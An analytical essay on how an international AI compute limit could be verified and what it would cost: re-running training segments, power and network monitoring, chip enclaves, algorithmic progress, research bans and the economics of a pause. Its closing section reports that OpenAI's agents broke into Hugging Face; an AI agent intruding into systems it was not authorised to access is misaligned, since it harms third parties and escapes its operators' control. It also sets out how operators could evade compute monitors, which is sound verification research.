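Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies to declare large-scale use, and suggest that a company could itself come under suspicion if it failed to report a customer's violation. But records of use don't show what anyone trained. A customer could divide a large job among several companies, and a government could order its own companies to falsify the records. Some frontier developers also own their data centers, so inspectors would have no outside supplier to ask.

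Inspectors can find out what a job was by repeating part of it. The developer keeps the code and data, and saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random. For each one, they start from the copy saved at its beginning, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the copy saved at its end.

The developer must not be able to alter the record after learning which segments the inspectors have chosen. To prevent this, the developer gives inspectors hashes of the files as the work proceeds and later has to produce files that match. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash.

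Suppose that a share *f* of the segments is false. One segment chosen at random is genuine with probability 1 − f, and *k* of them are all genuine with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the segments are false and inspectors re-run 60 at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. That chance is almost the same whether the full record has ten thousand segments or ten million. For the same 95% chance, inspectors would have to re-run about 300 segments if 1% were false, and about 3,000 if 0.1% were.

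In a large data center, a developer could hide a forbidden run by falsifying far less than 5% of the record. Ten thousand H100s at 40% of rated speed perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations a year, so a forbidden run of 10^24 would take up only 0.8% of the year's record. Inspectors would need to re-run about 370 randomly chosen segments from the year to have a 95% chance of catching it.

The formula also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If it did so only half the time, 60 re-runs would have a 78% chance of exposing at least one false segment when 5% are false. One reason a re-run might fail is that computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Inspectors then have to accept small mismatches, which a forger can exploit.

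For inference, Baker and colleagues list six causes of such mismatches and a remedy for each, including recording the random numbers and calculating with whole numbers. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully repeatable infrastructure, which suggests exact repetition is possible on a large scale. Deliberate forgery is a harder problem. A developer might be able to construct a record that passes a partial re-run without having done the declared work, and researchers still need better tests to detect such forgeries.

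Even a perfect match proves only that the declared job took place. If a company declares a biology model and the re-run reproduces it, inspectors know that the stated code and data produced the stated weights, but not whether the data were only about biology or whether the model can do other things. Somebody still has to examine the data and test the finished model, using criteria like those in the previous section. A re-run also gives no information about chips the company never declared.

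### Looking for undeclared work

Inspectors could look for undeclared work on known chips by comparing a site's electricity use with what the declared jobs should have needed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that this is difficult because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values that the chip multiplies, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy than inspectors expect and use the rest for other work.

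In calculations based on A100 measurements, a power reading could at worst leave room for hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity, so it is weak evidence on its own. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Under the strictest additional conditions considered, including re-running the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%.

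Whether 5.9% is good enough depends on the size of the site. If the same figure held for H100s, 500 of them could perform slightly less than 10^24 hidden operations a year. Ten thousand could perform about 1.8 × 10^25, enough for 18 runs at MIRI's limit. Baker and colleagues intended their checks for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they warn that smaller projects could go undetected within the margin of error of physical sensors. This is a real problem for a limit as low as MIRI's.

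A more sensitive method is to record what declared work looks like and investigate anything different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200. The detector learned only from recordings of declared work, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training under five disguises. In a day's recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used a tiny model with 168 million weights, and Kimpson did not tailor the disguises to the detector.

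The method depends on the quality of the recordings. If they leave out some kind of work that the operator honestly declared, the alarm is on almost constantly while that work runs, so inspectors can see that something is wrong. It is more dangerous if the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording, because the software may then accept training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings closely and test the monitor from time to time with hidden training of their own.

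A data center that serves the same chatbot all day could operate under this system, but a university cluster would struggle. An alarm means only that the work differs from the recordings. In Kimpson's test, undeclared non-AI computing kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. Scientists who regularly try new simulations or networks would need fresh recordings for many of them, so the system would most burden the research that a carve-out should protect. False alarms could also overwhelm the inspectors. At one per 8.8 hours for each chip, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day, but this rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm.

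Inspectors could also try to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the building. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway for the cables between a data center and the outside world. It hashes the traffic and sends inspectors only the hashes. The operator stores the traffic and must later produce whatever the inspectors select for checking in a secure facility. The gateway also changes technical details, such as message timing, in which an operator could hide information.

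A passive splitter in the cable lets the operator see everything that goes to the inspectors, so neither country has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Nobody has built the gateway yet, but its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would not prevent hidden training, and guards would still have to watch for other connections and for people carrying disks. The design is also based on a site that mainly serves chatbot customers. A genomics or weather center that exchanges huge files would probably need different equipment and rules.

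A secret project needs people as well as chips. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, all of which governments could begin with relatively little preparation. These methods can uncover hidden sites and hidden work at known sites. How well they work depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal those people are, but a training run just above MIRI's limit would probably involve far fewer people than a frontier project.

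### Could the chips keep the records?

A record made inside the chip could be more precise than any outside measurement, because the chip handles the actual code and data. Some chips already have a protected area, called an enclave, for confidential work. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how two parties who distrust each other can use one. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and signs a list of the hashes, using a secret number that the manufacturer built into it. Each party checks the signature, compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to, and only then sends in its data.

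Under a treaty, chips could sign a similar record of every job, or stop working without a valid license. The H100 has an enclave, and Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute used enclave technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test a model confidentially. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the technology needs more research before it is ready for treaty use. For now, it is better suited to checks on a single chip than to certifying a frontier run across a cluster.

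Security is the larger obstacle. Baker and colleagues note that in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Software updates can fix some flaws, but others are in the hardware, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. China would also have to trust American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. If a manufacturer's signing keys leaked, someone could forge the reports.

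Licenses create another danger, since a rival that issued them could shut down a country's data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest that each country could license its own chips while the other sees every license but cannot refuse one. Scher and colleagues explain that MIRI's draft would start with ongoing physical access for inspectors and add on-chip controls once they were ready. That order makes sense, although the most intrusive inspections would come first.

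### Protecting patients, companies and state secrets

Inspectors need to examine the same kinds of machines that can hold patients' records, drug companies' unpublished data and classified government simulations. Some checks would expose far more of this information than others.

| Check | What it can establish | What a rival could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and chip counts | How much computing a site could do | Its location and size | Available now |
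| Cloud-provider records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Customers and the size of their projects | Records already exist |
| Meter on the building | Whether power use has the rhythm of training | When the site is busy | Simulations only |
| Probe on a chip | Whether it is training, or doing undeclared work | Possibly the model's design | Works on one chip |
| Link limits | That very large runs would be impractical | Very little | Minor changes to equipment |
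| Network gateway | Whether stored traffic matches the hashes | How much traffic there is | Designed but not built |
| Re-running segments | That a declared job took place | Code, weights and data, unless the computers are secure | Needs trusted computers |
| On-chip records | Which code and data a chip used | Only the agreed results, if the chip is secure | Needs research |

Probes that read physical signals from chips could also reveal the model running on them. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used such signals to reconstruct a model's design and even its weights. A treaty would therefore have to control who sees the detailed readings.

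Re-running the work exposes more sensitive information than any other check, because it requires the code, weights and data. Baker and colleagues propose doing it in a jointly guarded facility. The inspecting country would supply and operate the computers, so it could trust the result. The inspected country would control the doors, cables and radio signals, so only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail, could leave.

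The guarded facility would protect companies better than the supervised access to training data in MIRI's draft, which acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. An official who reads a company's training code can remember the idea without taking a copy. Isomorphic Labs has private data and unpublished methods, so it would have good reason to insist on the guarded facility.

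Storage is also a problem for medical data. Inspectors can't re-run a job unless somebody has kept the data, and some AI companies promise customers that they won't keep any. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners could store their own data, keep it in their own country, or delete it after a few days if the checks find nothing wrong. Small users might vouch for their data. A hospital with a few dozen chips could avoid most of these problems if negotiators accepted a chip count as enough proof that it had stayed below the main ban's threshold.

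Classified simulations are the hardest case. Neither government is likely to let the other re-run a weapons calculation, even in a guarded facility. Link limits might not help, because large simulations often need fast links too. Monitoring power use might not help either, because the simulations might resemble training. The best solution may be to keep such work on ordinary processors, or on so few AI chips that the other country would not worry about how they were used. Forty H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 40% of their rated speed, would take about a year to reach 10^24 operations. If a weapons laboratory insisted on keeping a thousand AI chips out of inspectors' sight, the other country would have no good way to rule out a forbidden run.

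## How long would a compute limit hold as methods improve?

A compute limit would weaken over time even if inspectors caught every violation. It caps the number of operations a developer may use to train a model, but researchers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number. They design networks that learn faster, pick better data and train small models on the answers of large ones. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually measure it by how much less computing a developer needs each year to match an existing model.

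Suppose a company trained a frontier model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP just before a treaty began. To match it within MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, somebody would have to cut the necessary computing 500-fold. If the amount falls by a factor of *r* each year, that takes:

log 500 ÷ log *r* years

The table shows how long the limit would hold at four rates of improvement, all within the 3- to 60-fold range that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives for published estimates. The last column shows how soon governments would have to lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP to keep the best legal model from improving.

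| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Time for a 5 × 10^26 model to become possible at 10^24 | Time for the limit to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 3.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

At the slowest of these rates, a fixed limit would prevent new training runs from matching today's best abilities for nearly six years. At the fastest, it would fail before inspectors had sealed processors, which Scher and Thiergart expect to take two to three years to develop and install.

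### Why the estimates differ

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers 2012 to 2023 and concentrates on pre-training, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), so it misses most of the recent gains from post-training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds the same rate using the prices customers pay. For frontier models, the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, but competition and cheaper chips explain part of that. Counting only open models and removing the fall in hardware prices left about threefold. In 2025 Amodei guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

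Sixfold is the top of the two- to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it may still be too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, almost all the evidence suggests that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. According to the same article, different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and most of the progress may come from better data. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed and finds a fall of only about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the 500-fold cut would take 13 years. If better data explain the difference, a treaty that stopped work on algorithms but not on data would slow progress much less than its drafters hoped.

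The figures of 16- and 60-fold measure how fast other developers catch up with a model that already exists. The MIRI analysis grouped models released from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, it fitted a line to the decline over time in the size of the smallest training run that had reached that score. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold decline a year, and a weighted average gives almost 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar comparison to check the results of a statistical model.

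Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because developers who are behind know that an ability is possible, may learn how the leader achieved it, and can train their models on text from the leading model.

The catch-up estimates are uncertain, however. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives rates for individual scores ranging from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Its guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lay between 2- and 200-fold. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which reduces the compute needed for training but increases the compute used in inference. But Shah agreed that threefold is too low for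 catching up. He predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall from 3.8 × 10^24 to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP within a year, a 13-fold drop.

The catch-up rate applies to abilities that already exist when a treaty's pause begins. MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep running existing models, so a developer could use them to write training data for a small, legal one. The DeepSeek model in Shah's forecast used less than four times the compute limit. If the compute needed to match it fell threefold a year, developers could do so legally after about 15 months. At Shah's rate, they could do so after about six months.

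The compute needed to build a system better than any in existence would probably fall more slowly, because developers would have no such system to copy from. Even if a limit of 10^24 FLOP failed to hold general models at their present level, it might still delay superintelligence for considerably longer.

### Would a pause slow the improvement?

All these rates come from years when developers were also building ever larger models, and the two trends may depend on each other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes save a larger share of the computing in a large run than in a small one. Training runs grew about fourfold a year, so the measured savings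 grew even without new ideas. A cap on the size of runs would stop that part of the growth. The result is extrapolated from smaller experiments, so it is suggestive at best.

Developers also need large runs to find out which ideas work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites reports from people in the industry that many methods that do well in a small test disappoint in a large one. Under a cap, researchers couldn't do the large test. But plenty of useful work needs little hardware. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. MIRI's draft lets anyone own the equivalent of 16 H100s without monitoring.

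A ban on the research itself would have a stronger effect. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on frontier methods would drop to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once the work was illegal, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a drop to 10% would make every time in the table ten times as long, and the limit would last 15 years even at the 60-fold rate. That assumption is crude because the remaining researchers might be unusually able or well funded, and might have AI models to help them.

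### A falling limit reaches smaller science models

Governments could instead lower the limit as methods improved. The limit in MIRI's draft dates from November 2025, so if methods become three times as efficient each year, it would already have to be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to be as strict as it was then. Governments would not have to control what anybody studies, but scientists would be allowed less compute every year.

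A limit that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell by a factor of three each year would drop below the training compute of the protein model xTrimo after six months and that of ESMC after 16 months. The smaller Evo 2 model would exceed it after about two years, AlphaFold 3 after less than three, Evo 1 after four, and the weather model Aurora before the end of the fifth year. These models would then need exemptions because methods for training chatbots had improved, even though the models themselves had become no more dangerous.

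Better methods might offset some of the loss, since methods from language models often work on proteins and DNA too and could let biologists build next year's ESMC with less computing. But biology is short of good data, and a more efficient method can only partly make up for that. It would also be risky to assume that the two fields will always progress at the same rate.

The limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall as well, because Scher and colleagues expect the size of a dangerous cluster to shrink at the same rate as the computing a dangerous model needs. The limit would drop from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and to one after two and a half. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

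This problem would affect exemptions based on training data less, since a model trained only on weather records stays narrow however low the limit is. But officials would have to process many more exemptions as the limit fell. Case-by-case review is manageable for the three models that need it now, but it would be much harder if every large project in structural biology needed it.

### Banning some AI research

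Restricting research is the other remedy, and Barnett thinks some restrictions would probably be necessary for any pause longer than a few months. Scher and colleagues accept that such bans are normally a bad idea, but they worry about both steady yearly gains and sudden ones. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress. A jump like that could make a treaty ineffective before anyone noticed. A method outside deep learning might need so little computing that no chip limit would matter.

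Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts research on better AI chips, on much more capable or cheaper general-purpose systems, and on ways of spreading a training run across many small sites. Officials would sort this research into a controlled category, which they would monitor, and a prohibited one. The draft bans funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, as well as conducting it.

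The draft's exemption for applied research is hardest to apply when scientists invent new methods. Evo 2, for example, uses a design called StripedHyena 2, which replaces much of the transformer with operations that need less computation, so that the model can read very long stretches of DNA. Reading long documents with less computation would also improve a chatbot. Officials would have to judge whether such a design "dramatically" reduced the computation that general systems need, probably before anybody had tried it on one.

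The sister version on the If Anyone Builds It website would probably restrict more of this work. It restricts any improvement to frontier methods, including network designs and ways of preparing data, that raises capabilities or efficiency even slightly. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and research into training methods suited to ordinary computers. That last rule would restrict research by a poorly funded university group trying to train a protein model on a few gaming cards.

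Officials could test a new scientific design on ordinary text before its inventors published it, and clear the design if it showed no advantage. This would be better than guessing from a written description. But a small test can miss an advantage that appears only in large models, as the transformer's history suggests, and a large test would exceed the cap. Some useful designs would go unpublished whether officials were strict or lenient. The narrower draft is clearly better for science, but the protection it offers depends on officials who would be blamed far more for clearing a dangerous idea than for blocking a harmless one.

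### Checking what researchers do

Research leaves fewer traces than a data center. Scher lists 28 ways to monitor it or make violations less likely, grouped by target: secret projects, known organizations, declared chips, and the spread of dangerous models and methods. Some could start quickly. For instance, governments could pay whistleblowers and offer their families asylum, or interview researchers with an official from their own country present. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

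The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and many in the field think a few hundred of them are critical. A government that recruited a group of these people for a secret program would have to explain where they had gone. But tens of thousands of people have relevant skills, and a breakthrough could come from someone outside the known group.

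Scher favors software that would read all the code at known organizations and flag any new training method, without showing the code to foreign inspectors. Inspectors would need to know that the software had read the real code and that nobody had tricked it. The draft's check of training code against the whitelist would also help. A secret group could still invent a new method on a few hidden chips, but it could not easily use it in a large declared data center.

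These checks would also affect some scientists. Scher counts organizations as high-risk if their legitimate work resembles the banned research, and a laboratory that designs new neural networks for genomes could well qualify. Its staff might have to register their plans in advance, submit papers for review and work on monitored computers. Scher suggests that automated review could be much faster than the ethics boards that approve medical studies, but concedes that predicting where research will lead is inherently difficult. He warns that governments could use the same powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

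He concludes that it is still unclear how easily countries could verify a research ban. The hardest problem is a secret data center, where a few experts could test ideas on hardware too small to find. Even with mediocre inspections, a ban would probably slow progress a good deal by scaring off investors and law-abiding researchers, but it would be unwise to count on it to stop progress altogether.

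### Agreeing when to raise the limit

A treaty also needs a way to relax its limits once they are no longer necessary. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that a cap on training compute alone would not pause AI development, even if it were below what developers commonly use for training runs today. He treats the cap as something governments raise in steps, and asks what should trigger each step.

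A date is the easiest trigger to verify, but it doesn't show whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the waiting time preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the risk better, but governments might disagree with its verdict. Technical tests can miss weaknesses. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none found a prompt that worked in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

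Finke therefore recommends that governments set a time limit and work out the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Any country could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data center so far took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

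At the slowest rate in the table, a fixed limit would last about five years. If methods improved threefold a year, they would improve 243-fold over the five-year term, and a legal run of 10^24 FLOP at the end would achieve as much as a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The limit would have largely lost its effect by the time governments met to discuss relaxing it. Finke's plan therefore needs research restrictions or a falling cap to work as he intends. The plan also favors any large country that wants the limits to end, since that country could refuse every proposal and every extension. Scher and colleagues want a treaty that can last for decades, because they think five years would reduce the danger but might not be enough to solve the safety problems.

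### When running a model is enough

MIRI's draft restricts training much more than inference, on the assumption that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues say the lighter limits on inference would no longer be enough once a model could do much of the work of AI research. Such a model could look for better training methods during inference, and those methods would offset the restrictions on hardware.

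Governments would then have to control inference too, which is much harder than controlling training. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit in the 1.28 terabytes of memory on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s. Even if a country deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to another country that it had erased every copy.

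In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously seem good enough that running them would bring superintelligence much closer. AI companies have since reported rapid progress in automating their research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need an outside check. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

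AI research is not yet a self-sustaining loop, in which AI systems build better successors without people and each generation speeds up the next. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents unpublished research questions from two projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had worked on the original projects rejected both results. These are only two cases, and the models have improved since. Nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow such a loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if better software alone could drive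 the loop, limits on hardware would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

The evidence is strong enough to reject unrestricted inference for every existing model. A company that stopped training but left thousands of copies of its best model working on new methods would not really have paused. The draft's ban on certain research would cover that work, but inspectors would need a way to detect it.

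Scher considers two ways to do so. Software could monitor users' prompts and models' answers, or chips could block any model not on an approved list. Monitoring would expose the unpublished work of scientists who use general models, and it might raise many false alarms, since a biologist's request for code to train a cell model closely resembles AI research. Approved lists would disrupt the use of narrow models less. Evo 2 and GenCast cannot write code, so officials could approve them once and let laboratories run them in private.

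Scher also suggests preventing new models from acquiring research skills at all, for example by capping code at 5% of their training data. A protein model would already meet that limit, but a general assistant for scientists might not, because much of its value comes from writing programs to analyze their data.

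## What would a pause do to existing data centers?

A ban on only the largest training runs would leave few chips idle for long, because the leading AI companies have more customers than they can serve. A halt to all frontier research would probably free more computing than customers could use within a year. Restricting inference as well would cut off the revenue that pays for the data centers.

### Where the computing goes

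The best-studied case is OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimates spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and nearly $2 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs, which produced released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, model-written training data, and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that published their accounts before going public. Final runs accounted for 12% of research computing costs at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, compared with slightly under 10% at OpenAI.

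OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about equally between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic leans more toward research. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, and the rest went to free access for the public.

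All of these shares are rough. OpenAI's 2024 figures come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread its research costs over several years. Anthropic's internal-use category combines research with ordinary inference by its staff. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs account for a larger share of the computing than of the spending.

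Research takes roughly half to two-thirds of a frontier company's computing, and final training runs take about a tenth of that, or perhaps a quarter. Epoch AI's central estimates of the chips used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence division and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number then running worldwide at about 16 million, under one assumption about how long new chips take to install.

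| What stops | H100-equivalents freed at the five companies | Share of the world's AI computing | Could customers use them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 300,000–400,000, or 900,000 at MiniMax's share | 2–3%, or 6% | Yes, probably within months |
| All frontier research | 3–4 million | 19–25% | Only some of them at first |
| Research and inference | 6.1 million | 38% | No |

The table treats the other three companies as dividing their computing the way OpenAI and Anthropic do, but they may not. If installation took longer and only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, the last share would rise to about half. All five companies are American, so including Chinese developers would raise the totals.

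### If only the largest training runs stop

Companies can use the chips from a canceled training run to serve customers instead. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could meet. The price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to buying by Anthropic and OpenAI. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI alone added about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At that pace, OpenAI would take about three months to add the 300,000 to 400,000 that this case would free at all five companies combined.

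Cloud companies, lenders and power suppliers would therefore lose almost nothing. Shareholders might lose more, because much of the price they paid for their shares reflects an expectation of better models.

This case is cheap partly because about nine-tenths of research spending would continue. The companies could use that spending to look for better methods or to improve existing models. A cap as low as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP would also forbid many larger experiments, but researchers could replace them with a great number of small ones on the same chips.

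### If all frontier research stops

MIRI's draft comes close to this case because it limits research as well as training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it "would impose costs on industry and financial markets", but they don't estimate the costs.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of how quickly customers could absorb the computing used for research. If the company had moved all its research computing to paying customers in the first half of 2026, those customers would have had about three and a half times as much computing. Anthropic's spending on serving customers grew 2.3-fold in a year, and at that rate they would need about 18 months to use all the extra capacity. Revenue has grown faster, reaching $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If customers' use of computing grew that fast, they would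 need about ten months.

Both estimates assume that customers keep wanting more of the same models. Some of the past growth in demand came from better models, so growth would presumably slow without them. But a model could sell for years if no company could replace it. GPT-5 had only four months before its successor arrived, and OpenAI probably didn't earn back the cost of developing it in that time, according to Epoch AI. Prices would probably fall under a treaty, though, because every company would have spare chips.

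Computing that companies have ordered but not yet received is a larger difficulty. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's contracts at about $800 billion in total over the coming decade. Some of that is conditional. *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi, counts about $450 billion in cloud agreements, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Once suppliers deliver everything in the five largest deals, Anthropic would owe an estimated $103 billion a year on average for those alone, more than twenty times what it was spending to serve paying customers in early 2026. A company that had stopped research would have no use for most of these machines unless its sales grew enormously.

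The laboratories would bear the first loss. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips, and none of the exit terms Tom's Hardware lists covers a government ban. The biggest exception is Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, which is renting it Nvidia chips for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic can leave that contract on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027. SpaceXAI would then have to find another customer while other companies were also trying to get rid of chips.

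Without that contract, the average bill drops to about $66 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was already running at $67 billion a year, so it could pay for many idle chips as long as its customers stayed, although it also has to pay its staff and the partners who resell Claude. It had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and its stock market listing in November raised another $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

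OpenAI looks weaker, at least on its reported accounts for 2025. It had $13 billion in revenue and spent $34 billion, nearly half of it on payments to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If it couldn't raise new money during a pause, Microsoft and its other suppliers would have to accept lower payments or take back the computing capacity.

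Google and Meta have more ways to use spare chips. Both can move them to the systems that choose advertisements and posts, and Google can also rent them to outside customers. Smaller cloud companies have fewer alternatives. Lambda and Nscale have each signed deals with Anthropic worth more than $40 billion, so they would be in serious trouble if Anthropic stopped paying. Small developers would suffer too. MiniMax and Z.ai had little business with customers to fall back on in the parts of 2025 covered by Epoch AI, when research took about 79% of MiniMax's computing budget and 95% of Z.ai's.

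Lenders would be at risk from weaker borrowers and from falling chip values. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion, kept off Anthropic's balance sheet, that banks were dividing among investors. If a pause put millions of chips on the rental market, rents would fall, and a lender who seized chips from a bankrupt company would recover less. It is unclear how much of this debt depends on frontier research.

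Power suppliers would lose less from existing sites. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If half of that capacity drew no power for a year, and electricity costs $60 a megawatt-hour, suppliers would lose about $500 million in sales, which is about 1% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. A company building a power plant for data centers that might never open could lose much more.

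### If inference is restricted too

The effect of restricting inference depends on which uses governments forbid. A ban on using models for AI research would idle few chips by itself. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use only 5% to 10% of its computing power to run AI models as researchers, and 35% for their experiments. Most of the freed capacity would therefore come from the experiments, which the previous case already stops.

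An overly broad rule could still cost AI companies a lot of revenue. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. If a filter against AI research also blocked ordinary programming, many of those customers would leave.

A ban on running frontier models at all would be far more damaging. The five companies would have no permitted frontier use for 6.1 million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic and OpenAI would lose nearly all their revenue. Anthropic's cash might cover two or three years of contract payments, and OpenAI would probably fail much sooner. The loss would then pass to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all rent computing to Anthropic and resell Claude. Amazon and Google would also lose on their investments in Anthropic.

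Companies would also be in the middle of building more data centers. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output, and Epoch AI reports that it takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Canceling future projects would save money, but the companies could not recover what they had spent on half-built ones.

Such a ban would also hurt scientists, because they use the same models. There is a strong case for starting with limits on research and saving a broad ban on inference for models that are dangerous to run.

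### The companies' own pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026 for safety reasons. In August, OpenAI slowed down after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI gave both reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety work. According to Axios, for two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning meant for deployment. Its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold until August 28.

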